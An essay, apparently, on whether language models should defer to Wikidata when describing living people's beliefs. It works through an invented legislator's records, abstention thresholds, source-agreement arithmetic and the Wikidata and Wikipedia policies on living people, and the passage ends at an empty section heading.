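# Should language models defer to structured knowledge bases when describing living people's beliefs?

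## Belief claims, database records and the two ways a model can answer

People sometimes ask large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, about other people's beliefs, such as whether a senator is religious or where a mayor stands on immigration. A belief claim is a statement that a named person holds a view, creed, ideology or position. A model can produce one from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, or by looking the person up in a database such as Wikidata, which is free, edited by volunteers and hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation. Deference means letting the database record settle the answer when it differs from what the model would have said on its own.

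Mira Oldane is an invented legislator who joined a party called the Civic Union in 2014 and left it in 2025 to sit as an independent. The Civic Union campaigns against nuclear power. Her Wikidata entry, also invented, lists her party membership with no end date and her religion as Methodism with no source. It has nothing on her view of nuclear power. A user asks a model which party she belongs to, what her religion is, and whether she supports nuclear power.

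### Four kinds of belief claim

"Oldane belongs to the Civic Union" is a claim of membership, which is the easiest sort of belief claim to check because the institution keeps a list of members. It is also barely a claim about belief, since membership only makes some views more likely. Some people join a party because it is the only one that wins in their district, or because a friend was standing for office. Others become members of a church because their parents had them baptized as infants. Even members who joined a party out of conviction reject parts of its platform.

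"Oldane is a Methodist" is a claim about a creed, and "Oldane is a socialist" would be a claim about an ideology. The best authority for either is the person's own declaration, so a record with no source lacks the evidence that would justify it. The labels are also coarse, since "Methodist" covers both a lay preacher and someone who last attended church at age twelve.

Positions on issues are narrower and harder to determine. A legislator may want to keep existing reactors running but oppose building new ones, or she may have voted for a nuclear bill because her party required it. A database field that records support for nuclear power as yes or no omits most of this detail.

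A quotation reports an event, such as Oldane saying on a certain day, in a certain debate, that a schools bill cost too much. If the words, the speaker and the date are right, the quotation stays accurate even if she thinks the opposite a year later. But present-tense claims about membership, creed or position can become false without anyone having made a mistake, because people convert, resign, are persuaded by something they read, or gain new constituents. A stale record is one that was once true, no longer is, and isn't marked as ended, like the record of Oldane's party membership.

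### Answering from memory

In parametric recall, a model answers from its weights alone, without looking anything up. It splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, so that the list for "Jordan" reflects the "Michael" before it. Layers of a different type, called multilayer perceptrons, recall the information stored in the weights.

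*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes an idealized case in which a layer combines the names "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single internal feature that stands for Michael Jordan. The weights leading out of that feature encode what training associated with him, such as basketball. Whenever the feature activates, the layer adds this information to the representation that the model is building. The final step converts the representation into probabilities for the next token, and the software picks one. Real models are messier because they represent far more features than they have neurons and spread each feature over many neurons. But this outline matches the broader survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes these layers as something close to a key-value store and as mainly responsible for factual recall.

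Two things about this mechanism matter for belief claims. Nothing in it attaches a date or a source to an association. And the last step always yields some token: if the association between Oldane and any religion is faint, "Methodist", "Catholic" and "I don't know" still compete on whatever training happened to make likely. (An athlete's sport is a much firmer fact than a politician's opinion, so the account carries over to belief claims only by analogy.)

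Recall also varies with the wording of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models gave inconsistent answers to paraphrased questions about the same fact, and in which models trained on "A is B" failed to infer "B is A". Its own analysis finds that the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks. So a model could name the Civic Union when a user asks for Oldane's party, but omit her when asked for the party's legislators.

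A model's capacity also limits how many facts it can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites estimates of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter from Allen-Zhu and Li and about 3.6 from Morris and colleagues. Lu and colleagues calculated that memorizing all of Wikidata would take a model of roughly a trillion parameters and a hundred passes over the facts. In ordinary training, only famous people's biographies are repeated that often. Even when a model has stored a fact, recalling it may be the harder part, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the bottleneck.

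### Answering from a source

In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, the model or the software around it searches an outside source for text or data when a user asks a question. The results go into the prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer using both. *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), a press release from Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata, promises that the technique will bring fewer wrong answers, more current ones, and sources that users can trace. These are a developer's hopes for its own product, though each has a plausible mechanism.

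Retrieval doesn't change a model's weights, so parametric recall continues while the model processes the record. A knowledge conflict occurs when the record and the model's recall give different answers. A model can also fail to use the right evidence when it is in the prompt. Models that search in several rounds add each batch of results to the conversation, which makes the input longer. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) cites studies of long inputs in which models missed evidence depending on its position and became less accurate as the input grew.

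### What a Wikidata record contains

*Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) defines a knowledge base as a collection of machine-readable facts about the real world. A structured knowledge base stores each fact as a subject, a property and a value. In Wikidata, the subject is an item with its own number. Elvis Presley the singer is Q303, while the album *Elvis Presley* is Q610926. This is an advantage over a model's recall for belief claims, because two politicians with the same name have different numbers and their views are stored separately, provided that the search finds the right politician.

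Oldane's two records look like this, in a notation adapted from Wikidata research:

```
(Mira Oldane, member of political party, Civic Union) [start time: 2014]
    rank: normal
    reference: parliamentary biography, retrieved 2022

(Mira Oldane, religion or worldview, Methodism) [ ]
    rank: normal
    reference: none
```

The square brackets hold qualifiers, the details attached to a record. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, give the example of George C. Scott's marriage to Colleen Dewhurst, which has qualifiers for its start in 1960 and its end in 1965. Without those dates, the record would show a marriage with no end. The paper calls such qualifiers contextual because they restrict when or where a statement holds. Some other qualifiers express uncertainty, and removing either kind changes the statement's meaning. Additional qualifiers can be removed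 without changing it.

Most records have no qualifiers. Falquet and Aljalbout found them on about 20 percent of statements as of January 1, 2025, or 332 million out of 1.62 billion. By their counts, nearly two thirds of those qualified statements have nothing to do with beliefs: about 180 million give a person's place in a publication's author list, and another 33 million specify the filter used to measure a star's brightness. The share of party memberships with dates could be much higher or lower than 20 percent, but a date can't be assumed. Weikum and colleagues describe validity dates in knowledge bases generally as optional, but very important as the world changes.

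Rank is a coarser signal. Editors can mark a statement as preferred, usually because it is the most current, or as deprecated, because it contains a known error. All other statements keep the default rank, normal. When Oldane resigned, the old membership should have stayed in place, since it had been true, but with an end date, which nobody added.

A reference gives the source of a statement, so readers can see who made the claim, where and when. Each statement should have at least one reference, and Wikidata has further rules for living people, but the software accepts statements without any, such as the one about Oldane's religion.

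### How a model reaches the record

Wikidata held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase* credits over 24,000 volunteers with checking, updating and expanding them. That is about 5,000 entries per volunteer, so a resignation in a minor party could easily go unnoticed for a year.

People traditionally search this kind of data with the query language SPARQL. A query might select every party listed on Oldane's item without an end date, a sensible way to exclude former parties. It would return the Civic Union. The filter works only where editors have entered end dates.

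Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) write in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* that writing such queries requires knowing the syntax, the details of the server, and how the database organizes its contents. Their system, which uses language models to translate questions into SPARQL, came first of eight in that competition, with accuracy up to 59 percent higher than the runner-up's. A gap that wide suggests that the software around a model matters a great deal. The deployed version serves bioinformatics databases, so the score should not be taken as a forecast for questions about legislators.

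The Wikidata Embedding Project provides another way to search Wikidata. Wikimedia Deutschland launched it on October 1, 2025, with the companies Jina AI and DataStax. An embedding turns a piece of text into a vector, an ordered list of numbers that represents its meaning. In an example from Wikimedia Deutschland's *Glossary Wikidata Embedding Project* (2025), "dog" gets a vector close to that of "puppy" and far from that of "car". A search can therefore find a relevant item even if it contains none of the user's words.

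Wikidata's *Vector Database* page explains the preparation. Software writes each item out as text, with its name, description, aliases and statements, including qualifiers. It cuts long items into chunks that all repeat the name and description, and an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector. At question time the system embeds the query and looks for nearby vectors while an ordinary keyword search runs in parallel. It then merges the ranked lists by giving each item the score

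$$\sum_{r} \frac{1}{k + r(\text{item})}$$

where r(item) is the item's position in each list and k is usually 60. An item in second place on two lists (2/62) beats one that comes first on a single list (1/61), which favors items that match both the words and the sense of a question.

Wikidata's vector database covers only the roughly 23 million items that have at least one Wikipedia article, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*. A local councillor with no article therefore has no vector. The latest build, from July 17, 2026, used a snapshot from May, so it doesn't include edits made in June. Wikidata presents the search results as starting points, not direct answers. According to heise's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*, the operators recommend using the vector search to find the right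 record and then reading its structured data.

A model does that second part through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools. Wikidata has had an MCP server since October 2025. Saadé (2025), who manages the project, writes in *Wikidata MCP* that one of its aims is to reduce invented identifiers. A model that writes a SPARQL query from memory has to supply Oldane's item number, and if it recalls the wrong one, the database will return an accurate record about somebody else. With the server, the model searches for the item first and copies the number from the result.

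The tool the model uses next determines how much of the record it sees. Wikidata's *MCP* page describes two tools for reading an item. "Get Statements" lists all the item's statements at once but leaves out qualifiers, references and deprecated values. "Get Statement Values" includes them but reads only one property at a time. For Oldane, "Get Statements" returns "member of political party: Civic Union" and "religion or worldview: Methodism", which look equally well supported. "Get Statement Values" shows that the party membership began in 2014, that its source dates from 2022, and that the religion has no source. Neither tool can show that she resigned, and neither returns anything about her views on nuclear power.

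It is unclear how often assistants take this route. *Wikidata Search Traces* describes Wikidata as poorly integrated into conversational search, and Wikimedia Deutschland reports 100,000 to 150,000 accesses a month to the vector database, which is modest for a service that any developer can use for free.

### Deference and its alternatives

A deference policy determines when a model follows the record, follows its own recall, reports both, or declines to answer. Abstention means declining and explaining that the evidence is insufficient. If a model applied each option without exceptions, it would treat Oldane as follows.

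| Policy | Party | Religion | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the record | Civic Union, which has been wrong since 2025 | Methodist, on no stated authority | No record to follow |
| Follow recall | Civic Union, unless training included enough text about her departure | Whatever the training text made likely | Probably "against", from her old party's platform |
| Report both | Wikidata's entry, with its dates, beside the recalled answer | Wikidata's unsourced entry beside the recalled answer | The recalled guess alone |
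| Decline | No answer, although her years in the party are well documented | No answer | No answer |

The party question is harder because the record and the model's recall may well agree. Eleven years of news coverage place Oldane in the Civic Union, and so does Wikidata. A policy that acts only on knowledge conflicts would therefore not apply. The agreement is also weak confirmation, because Wikimedia Deutschland notes that technology companies have trained AI systems on Wikidata's data for years, so the recalled answer may be partly a copy of the record. The model can address both problems by attributing the claim to its source. "Wikidata lists her as a member from 2014, citing a 2022 biography" is true, and it tells the user how old the evidence is. A model can write that sentence only if it has called the slower tool.

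Deference as defined doesn't cover Oldane's view on nuclear power, because the database has no record of it. The empty result means only that no editor has entered a view, and she may have spoken on the subject every week for a decade. A model that answers from recall instead will probably turn her former membership into a current opinion, which is the inference that membership supports least well. Any workable policy must specify what the model does when the database has no record.

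## The arguments for and against deference, and a decision rule

The main argument for deference is that a knowledge base's mistakes are easier to correct than a language model's. If Oldane's Wikidata entry gives the wrong party, anyone can open it, read the biography that an editor cited, and change the entry in a minute. Nobody can do that with a model's weights. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) describe prompting GPT-3 for the town where the mathematician Alan Turing died. It answered Warrington, though he died in Wilmslow. They suspected that the error came from reports of a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent in London, but they couldn't confirm this, and confirming it wouldn't have told them which weights to change.

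Models have improved since 2021, but *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) still describes facts stored in their weights as hard to inspect, correct or selectively update. It proposes something close to pure deference, training a model to produce a special token whenever it is about to state a fact. Software then pauses the model, looks up the subject and property in a knowledge base, inserts the value, and lets the model continue. Edits to the knowledge base take effect immediately, and the software can mark each inserted value so that readers can trace it. With this method, a model with 0.6 billion parameters was more factually accurate than larger ones. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) argues more generally that what a model has absorbed in its weights is indispensable for fluent writing but can't serve as the authoritative record on which others build.

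There is also a statistical argument for deference when the person is obscure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a lower bound on how often a well-calibrated model errs on facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. The error rate is at least roughly the share of its training examples of such facts that state one found nowhere else in the data. A minor legislator's religion may well appear only in one local newspaper profile. Beliefs aren't quite as arbitrary as birthdays, since region, party and family make some likelier, and a model can use those clues to beat chance. But then it is guessing from a stereotype, and it will be wrong most often about people who differ from their neighbors.

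### What deference loses

Coarse labels do more damage when a model defers to them than they do in the database. A model may have been trained on twenty interviews in which Oldane explains her politics. If it defers, it replaces all of that with one word, because the database has one field for politics. Razniewski and colleagues point out that a knowledge base can hold only the kinds of relation its designers included. In 2021, none of the major ones could express even a relation as simple as who worked with whom.

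When the knowledge base holds several values for one property, Crespin and colleagues' software picks one at random. That is fine for a sentence about an award that Elvis Presley won, since any of his awards will do. But for a politician with one current party and two former ones, it would name a former party two times in three.

Most positions have no record. When a lookup comes back empty, Crespin and colleagues let the model fall back on recall, and they train it to do so by making one in ten lookups fail. This is reasonable for the population of a town, but not for Oldane's view of nuclear power. A model can also mistake a gap for a denial. Razniewski and colleagues found that Wikidata listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun as a French citizen but omitted his American citizenship. Nothing in the entry was false, but a model that treated it as complete would have answered wrongly. Wikidata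 editors can record a known absence, as they did by entering "no value" for Turing's spouse, but ordinary gaps are unmarked.

One bad edit to a knowledge base can reach every system that defers to it. Of the problems raised as objections to deference, this one has caused the most public embarrassment. In May 2018, Google's information box listed "Nazism" as an ideology of the California Republican Party. According to Fortune (2018), Google said that none of its employees had added the word and attributed it to vandalism of Wikipedia. *Google blames Wikipedia for linking California GOP to Nazism* (2018) cites Wikipedia's change logs, which show that users had inserted the word twice and that the first insertion stood for almost a week. Five weeks later, someone added a date of death to the Wikidata entry of Stan Lee, the comic-book writer, who was still alive. Apple's assistant Siri then told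 users that he had died on July 2, according to Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018). That error seems to have lasted less than a day.

These cases have limits as evidence against deference. Only the first involves an ideology, and it concerns a party, not a person. Both errors also disappeared within days, while an error in a model's weights can last until the developer retrains it. But many people will notice a false entry about a state party or a celebrity. Oldane's item may have no regular readers, so a false entry for religion could stay there for years.

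Corrections to a database don't always reach the assistants that use it. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Why Siri Has An Offensive Answer When You Ask It* traced a racist definition of "Indian" to a Wikipedia edit of June 8, 2017, which Apple's system had apparently stored. The link beneath Siri's answer led to a blank page. A single correction therefore fixes the error only for assistants that read the live record. Also, if every assistant defers to the same database, a user who compares their answers learns nothing from their agreement.

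### Deferring to the person instead

A third position, besides trusting or distrusting the record, is that a model should defer to the person's own dated statement and use the record only to find it. Wikidata's *Verifiability*, a proposed policy that editors have not adopted, supports this position. It describes Wikidata as a "secondary knowledge base" that collects references and links to them. In its example, Wikidata gives the figure for Germany's population found in a particular source, such as *The World Factbook*, rather than stating what the population is. By that standard, a model shouldn't call Oldane a Methodist just because Wikidata does, since Wikidata only reports what is in other sources.

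The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) surveys the reasons for putting a person's own word first. Few philosophers now think that people are infallible about their own minds. In the entry's example, Kate trusts her mother but accepts her therapist's mistaken view that she doesn't, and so misreports her own attitude. Perhaps the most widely accepted position is that self-knowledge is more secure than other empirical knowledge, but not certain. A competing approach, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, bases people's authority about their own minds on social practice. On this view, someone who replies "no, you don't" to "I believe that it's raining" has misunderstood the conventions of conversation.

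These accounts have different implications when other evidence contradicts what a person says she believes. If her statement is simply good evidence, a long enough voting record can outweigh it, but a model that overrules her is overstepping, even when it is right, if her authority is a matter of convention. In either case, the model can report both her statement and her votes and let the user judge.

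A more specific doubt comes from experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people said they preferred one of several identical products for its quality, when its position on display had apparently driven their choice. Wilson later conceded that such results concern the unconscious causes of decisions, not people's access to their current states. So they give much more reason to doubt Oldane's account of why she opposes nuclear power than to doubt that she opposes it.

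The larger problem with politicians is that they may not say what they believe. Oldane may know what she thinks about nuclear power and tell voters something else. Wikidata's proposed page accepts blogs and other self-published material as sources about their own authors only if the material is clearly not self-serving, and a campaign website plainly is self-serving. Journalists have a convention of not attributing statements with verbs such as "believe" or "feel" because, as textbook guidance hosted by Oxford University Press explains, they know only what their sources tell them. "Oldane said in March that she opposes new reactors" is true whether or not she meant it.

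This position seems right for creeds, ideologies and views on issues. It is weaker for membership, where the institution's list is better evidence than the memory of someone who may have forgotten to renew. It also requires the person to have made a statement that can be found, and many people never have. Without one, a model has to judge whether its other evidence is good enough.

### When an answer is worth giving

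Suppose that a right answer gains b, a wrong one costs c, and abstention scores 0. If the answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

$$pb - (1-p)c$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong claim about a person's beliefs does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (b = 1, c = 9), the model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right.

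Others have reached the same rule in different notation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling models to answer only when their confidence exceeds t, with a penalty of t/(1−t) for mistakes, which is 9 when t is 0.9. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, award 1−τ for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, which puts the threshold at τ. They credit Chow with formalizing the trade-off between errors and refusals. Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", which sets c to zero and makes guessing always the best strategy.

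Without instructions on when to abstain, language models may answer even at low confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B was given no threshold and tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. If its confidence were accurate, that threshold would be sensible when a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

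The penalty of 9 is a judgment, and it should vary with the claim. Calling a Methodist a Presbyterian is a small error, but a false report that someone has left Islam could put her in danger in some countries. Raising the penalty to 99 for such a claim would raise the threshold to 99 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that penalties should ideally match real harms but calls this impractical, since the harms depend on the application and its users. It instead proposes stating a threshold openly, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

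The rule ignores the harm that abstaining can do, since the user may then ask a worse source. If that harm is a, the threshold falls to (c−a)/(b+c), so a harm of 1 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.8. The rule also assumes that a right answer does good, but when someone keeps her religion private, publishing it correctly may do net harm. In that case b is negative, and no probability is high enough to justify answering.

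The bigger difficulty is estimating p, the model's chance of being right. Terven and colleagues note that the rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that its estimate of p is accurate. On one of their two question sets, their best method scored worse than a system that always abstained. Estimating p from something other than the model's own confidence would help, for example by comparing the record with what the model recalls.

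### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Razniewski and colleagues suggested using a language model as a "second opinion" on new facts that editors might add to a knowledge base. The language model's answer can also be compared with the knowledge base when a user asks a question. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) provides the mathematics for this comparison. Its basic model assumes that each question has one true value and n false ones, that each source has a fixed accuracy, and that a source that errs is equally likely to give any of the false values.

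In an example with invented figures, the record is right 90 percent of the time and recall is right 70 percent of the time. There are five possible values, so n = 4, and the two sources err independently. Later sections give measured error rates.

| Outcome | Calculation | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.9 × 0.7 | 63% |
| Both wrong, same value | 0.1 × 0.3 × 1/4 | 0.75% |
| Record right, recall wrong | 0.9 × 0.3 | 27% |
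| Recall right, record wrong | 0.1 × 0.7 | 7% |
| Both wrong, different values | 0.1 × 0.3 × 3/4 | 2.25% |

The knowledge base record and the model's recall agree on 63.75 percent of questions, and when they agree, the answer is right 98.8 percent of the time (63/63.75). When they disagree, the record is right only 74.5 percent of the time (27/36.25), the model's recall is right 19.3 percent of the time, and neither is right 6.2 percent of the time.

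When recall disagrees with the record, the probability that the record is correct falls from 90 percent to below 75 percent, even though recall is much less reliable. A model that always defers ignores this information. With b = 1 and c = 9, always following the record averages zero per question, the same as never answering. Always following recall averages −2, and answering only when the two agree averages 0.56.

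Deference is still the right policy when a mistake does less than about 2.9 times as much harm as a right answer does good. In that case, which might fit a trivia app, the model should follow the record even when its recall disagrees. The stakes are higher for claims about living people's beliefs, so there the model should report both answers or abstain. If it reports both, it should not write "Some sources give a different party" unless it has found those sources, because the recalled answer has no source. A recalled answer that conflicts with the record is more useful as a reason to search again than as a claim to report.

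### When the two sources aren't independent

The 98.8 percent figure depends on the language model and the knowledge base being independent. That is harder to defend now that developers train on Wikidata itself than it was in 2021, when Razniewski and colleagues described the model's perspective as largely independent. Dong and colleagues also count it as copying when two sources took a value from the same place, such as a newspaper profile that an editor cited and that also appeared in the training text.

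Let s be the probability that the recalled value is a copy of the record's value. The rest of the time, recall works independently and is right 70 percent of the time as before. The chance that an agreed answer is right becomes

$$\frac{0.9s + 0.63(1-s)}{s + 0.6375(1-s)}$$

If the model copied none of its answers from the record, an answer on which the two agree is correct 98.8 percent of the time. That falls to 96.3 percent when the share of copied answers, s, is 0.2, and to 93.4 percent when s is 0.5. If every answer is copied, it is 90 percent, the accuracy of the record alone. Copying also makes agreement more common, raising it from 64 percent of questions with no copying to 82 percent when s is 0.5. Disagreement remains as informative as before, because a faithful copy can't disagree with the record. A developer who suspects heavy copying should therefore give less weight to agreement,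 but not to disagreement.

Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Accurate sources often agree because both are right, but independent sources rarely make the same error. In the example, independent sources would share an error on 0.75 percent of all questions, or one in thirteen of those the record gets wrong. A developer could collect Wikidata entries known to be false and count how often a model repeats the false value from memory. A rate far above one in thirteen would suggest a common origin.

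Real errors don't spread evenly across the possible wrong answers. When someone gets a politician's party wrong, the wrong answer is usually her old party. If every error fell on a single false value, agreement would give 95.5 percent confidence, even between fully independent sources. Dong and colleagues also restrict their model to facts that don't change over time, such as the author of a book. Party membership and opinions do change, and one change can make every older source wrong in the same way.

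### How a record ages

A simple way to allow for this is to let reliability decay. Suppose that a record was right with probability r₀ when someone last checked it, and that each year a fraction h of the people concerned change without an editor noticing. After t years its reliability is

$$r(t) = r_0(1-h)^t$$

Here are three invented rates of decline for a record that was 97 percent reliable when checked. The slowest might suit a religious belief, the middle one a party membership, and the fastest a position on a current political issue.

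| Unrecorded changes per year | Reliability after four years | Time until it falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95.1% | about 15 years |
| 2% | 89.5% | about 3.7 years |
| 10% | 63.6% | under 9 months |

A constant rate is crude, since politicians tend to switch parties around elections and splits. The date of the last check is also hard to establish. The best available proxy is the date an editor retrieved the reference, because a recent edit elsewhere on the item doesn't show that anyone checked this statement. The model's training text ages too. If it is as old as the record, agreement between them confirms what was true then but doesn't show whether it has changed since.

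### The rule applied to Oldane

An editor retrieved the source for Oldane's party membership four years ago, in 2022. At the middle rate, the record is 89.5 percent reliable, just below the 90 percent threshold. The model's recall matches the record but is no more up to date, so the model should search for a newer source, ideally from Oldane herself. If it finds her resignation statement, it can answer that she announced in 2025 that she was leaving the Civic Union to sit as an independent.

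If it finds nothing, it can still attribute the membership to Wikidata, with the date of the source. Suppose that this attribution is worth half as much to the user as a plain answer and is accurate 99 percent of the time. With the same penalty of 9 for an error, it scores about 0.4, against −0.05 for stating flatly that she is a member and 0 for abstaining. (Had the invented rate been 1 percent a year, the flat statement would have cleared the threshold and been wrong. The rule controls how often a model errs across many people, and it can't protect each one of them.)

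Attribution isn't enough to justify repeating the record of her religion. The record has no reference, so the model has no date from which to calculate decay and users have no source to check. "Wikidata lists her as a Methodist" would be accurate, but many users would conclude that she is one. Similarly, "Wikipedia lists Nazism among the party's ideologies" was accurate for almost a week in May 2018. The model should look for Oldane's own words about her faith. If it finds none, it should say that it has no sourced information and not mention Methodism.

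Mira Oldane's Wikidata item doesn't record a view on nuclear power, so the model's answer should depend on whether she has spoken about it. The item may still help the model identify the right Mira Oldane and find her website or parliamentary page, where it can look for speeches. If it finds one on nuclear power, it should report what she said and when. Otherwise it should say that it found no statement from her, without adding that her former party campaigns against nuclear power, because a user would probably take that as her opinion.

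## What Wikidata records about living people's beliefs, and how reliable it is

The last section's example used an invented accuracy of 90 percent. To replace it with a real figure, a developer would need to know how often Wikidata has a record of a person's belief and how often that record is right. There are good counts of how many politicians have such a record. The evidence on whether the records are right is mostly indirect, and comes from how Wikidata defines the relevant fields, what its rules require of editors, and a few errors that reached the news.

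### The properties that bear on belief

Four Wikidata properties bear directly on what a person believes. Each has a short description to guide editors, and all four descriptions are loose.

| Property | What a record can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Member of political party | A present or past tie to a named party | Whether the tie still holds, unless an editor adds an end date; which of the party's policies the person rejects |
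| Religion or worldview | A link to a church, a creed or a secular outlook | Whether the person believes, practices or was only baptized |
| Political ideology | A label such as "social liberalism" | Who applied the label, unless there is a reference; what it implies for any one issue |
| Political alignment | A place on the left-right scale, such as "left-wing" | Views that differ from issue to issue |

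Wikidata's party property covers any party of which a politician "is or has been a member or otherwise affiliated", according to a list of properties on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Taken literally, this means Oldane's record remained true after she resigned from the Civic Union, because she has been a member. But when a user asks which party she belongs to, a model will treat the record as a statement of current membership, which is out of date. "Otherwise affiliated" could also cover someone who ran on a party's ticket or sat with its group without ever joining.

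The same list gives "faith", "denomination", "follower of religion" and "religious affiliation" as other names for the religion property, although these are different claims. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023), a study of software that removes personal details from documents, reproduces the property's full description, which covers any religion "associated with this subject". Editors use the property for organizations and religious buildings as well as people.

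The descriptions of two neighboring properties are much stricter. Editors should fill in a person's ethnic group only on "a VERY high standard of proof", which generally means that the person claims it or that scholars widely agree. They should enter a sexual orientation only if the person has stated it unambiguously, or if historians have come to agree on it after the person's death. The descriptions of religion, ideology and alignment set no such condition. It is hard to see why religion should get less protection than ethnicity, given what a false report of someone's religion can lead to in some countries. (Editors can reword a description at any time, and these versions date from 2023 or earlier.)

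Most values also have to be Wikidata items themselves. EveryPolitician, a project that collects data on politicians, warns contributors that they may need to create an item before they can link to it. In its example, a search for Kenyan members of parliament returned more than 450 results, but Wikidata had no item for the position itself. An editor who wants to record membership of a tiny party or an unusual creed has the same problem. The quick solution is to link to the nearest existing item, which will often be less specific than the person's actual affiliation.

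### Wikidata's rules for living people

Wikidata has a policy that editors should take special care with information about living people, which it applies to properties rather than individuals. The portal of MaRDI, a German research-data project for mathematics, has copies of the property that links other properties to this policy, *living people protection class*, and of one of the classes, *property that may violate privacy*. The latter contains the most relevant standard, which is that editors should generally leave such a property blank for a living person unless the value is "widespread public knowledge or openly supplied by the individual themselves".

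A value has to pass only one of those two tests. If every newspaper has reported a politician's conversion but he has never discussed it, the record still passes as public knowledge. Public knowledge seems good enough for party membership, because the party can confirm it. It is weaker evidence of religion, since all the newspapers may be repeating one profile and the only person who could confirm it has stayed silent.

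*Ethical Considerations of Including Gender Information in Open Knowledge Platforms* (Lindsey, Suiter and Hanselman, 2022) lists unmarried partner, medical condition, and sex or gender among the properties in this class. None of those is a belief, so the examples don't show that editors hold religion or party to the same standard, but a model can still do so. Oldane's party membership passes because an official biography lists it, while her Methodism has no reference and fails both tests.

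Wikidata enforces references only lightly. Some properties require a reference, but others don't. Lindsey and colleagues explain that date of birth requires one but sex or gender does not, even though editors class it as a privacy risk. Even when a reference is required, an editor can save a statement without one. The software then displays a small triangular warning beside the statement so that somebody might add a source later. This may work well for people who look at the page, but an assistant that reads the item through a tool that omits references gets only the value, with no sign that a reference is missing.

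### Wikipedia's stricter rule

English Wikipedia, which is hosted by the same foundation, has stricter requirements than Wikidata. Under the May 2024 version of its policy on biographies of living persons, editors may use categories for religious belief, or the lack of one, only if the person has publicly identified with the belief and it is relevant to their public life. The same conditions apply to lists and to infoboxes, the panels of key facts beside an article.

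The policy's reason for this, that a category name can't carry a disclaimer, applies to databases too. An article can explain that Oldane attended a Methodist school, lost her faith as a student and returned to church after her father died, but the category can only be "Methodists". A value in Wikidata's religion field has the same defect. Qualifiers can add context, but most statements have none.

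Wikipedia gives political labels less protection than religion or sexual orientation, because its rule on self-identification doesn't cover party or ideology. For a contentious political label, editors need reliable sources that commonly describe the person that way. Wikipedia's article could therefore call Oldane a socialist over her objections if enough newspapers did, but its infobox could call her a Methodist only if she had said she was one. Editors may not put living people in categories for racism, sexism or extremism. The policy also tells them to remove unsourced contentious claims about living people without waiting for a discussion. On Wikidata, such a claim can stay indefinitely with a warning triangle beside it.

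The self-identification condition applies directly to language models, because a wrong label does the same harm wherever it appears. It is less clear how the relevance condition applies. An encyclopedia shows its infobox to every reader, including those who only wanted Oldane's birth date, whereas an assistant usually mentions her religion because someone asked. Being asked makes the relevance test easier to satisfy for a senator, whose voters may have reason to want to know, but it doesn't help much when the subject is a private individual and the person asking is a curious neighbor.

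Wikipedia's rule also has a gap, because some articles take their infoboxes from Wikidata. In November 2025, an editor raised this on Wikipedia's *Biographies of living persons/Noticeboard* (2025), where editors discuss how to apply the policy. The article on Ekaterina Kotrikadze, a journalist, used a template that fetched every available field from Wikidata. Her date of birth had a source, but readers had to click through to Wikidata to find it. Her university and an award appeared in the infobox but not in the article's text.

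At least five experienced editors agreed within a week that such infoboxes were a bad idea for living people, and one of them replaced Kotrikadze's with an ordinary one. Nobody in the thread defended the template as it stood. One editor pointed out that Wikidata is a separate project and doesn't have to follow Wikipedia's policies. Another said that people editing Wikidata may not realize they are also changing a Wikipedia article. That editor had found an infobox that placed the drag queen La Voix in three different *Britain's Got Talent* competitions, apparently without evidence.

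A few volunteers discussed this without a formal vote, and none of the disputed fields recorded a belief. But an assistant that answers from Wikidata, like that infobox, displays a value far from its source, and whoever entered the value probably never expected a chatbot to give it as an answer. If experienced editors won't accept an unsourced date of birth displayed this way, an unsourced religion is harder to defend.

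Wikipedia's *Wikidata/2018 Infobox RfC* (2018), an earlier request for comment, describes software modules that import only statements with a reference and can suppress chosen fields. A developer could partly remedy the problem by giving an assistant both filters, so that it ignores unsourced statements about living people and omits a person's religion unless the reference leads to that person's own words.

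### How many people have a record

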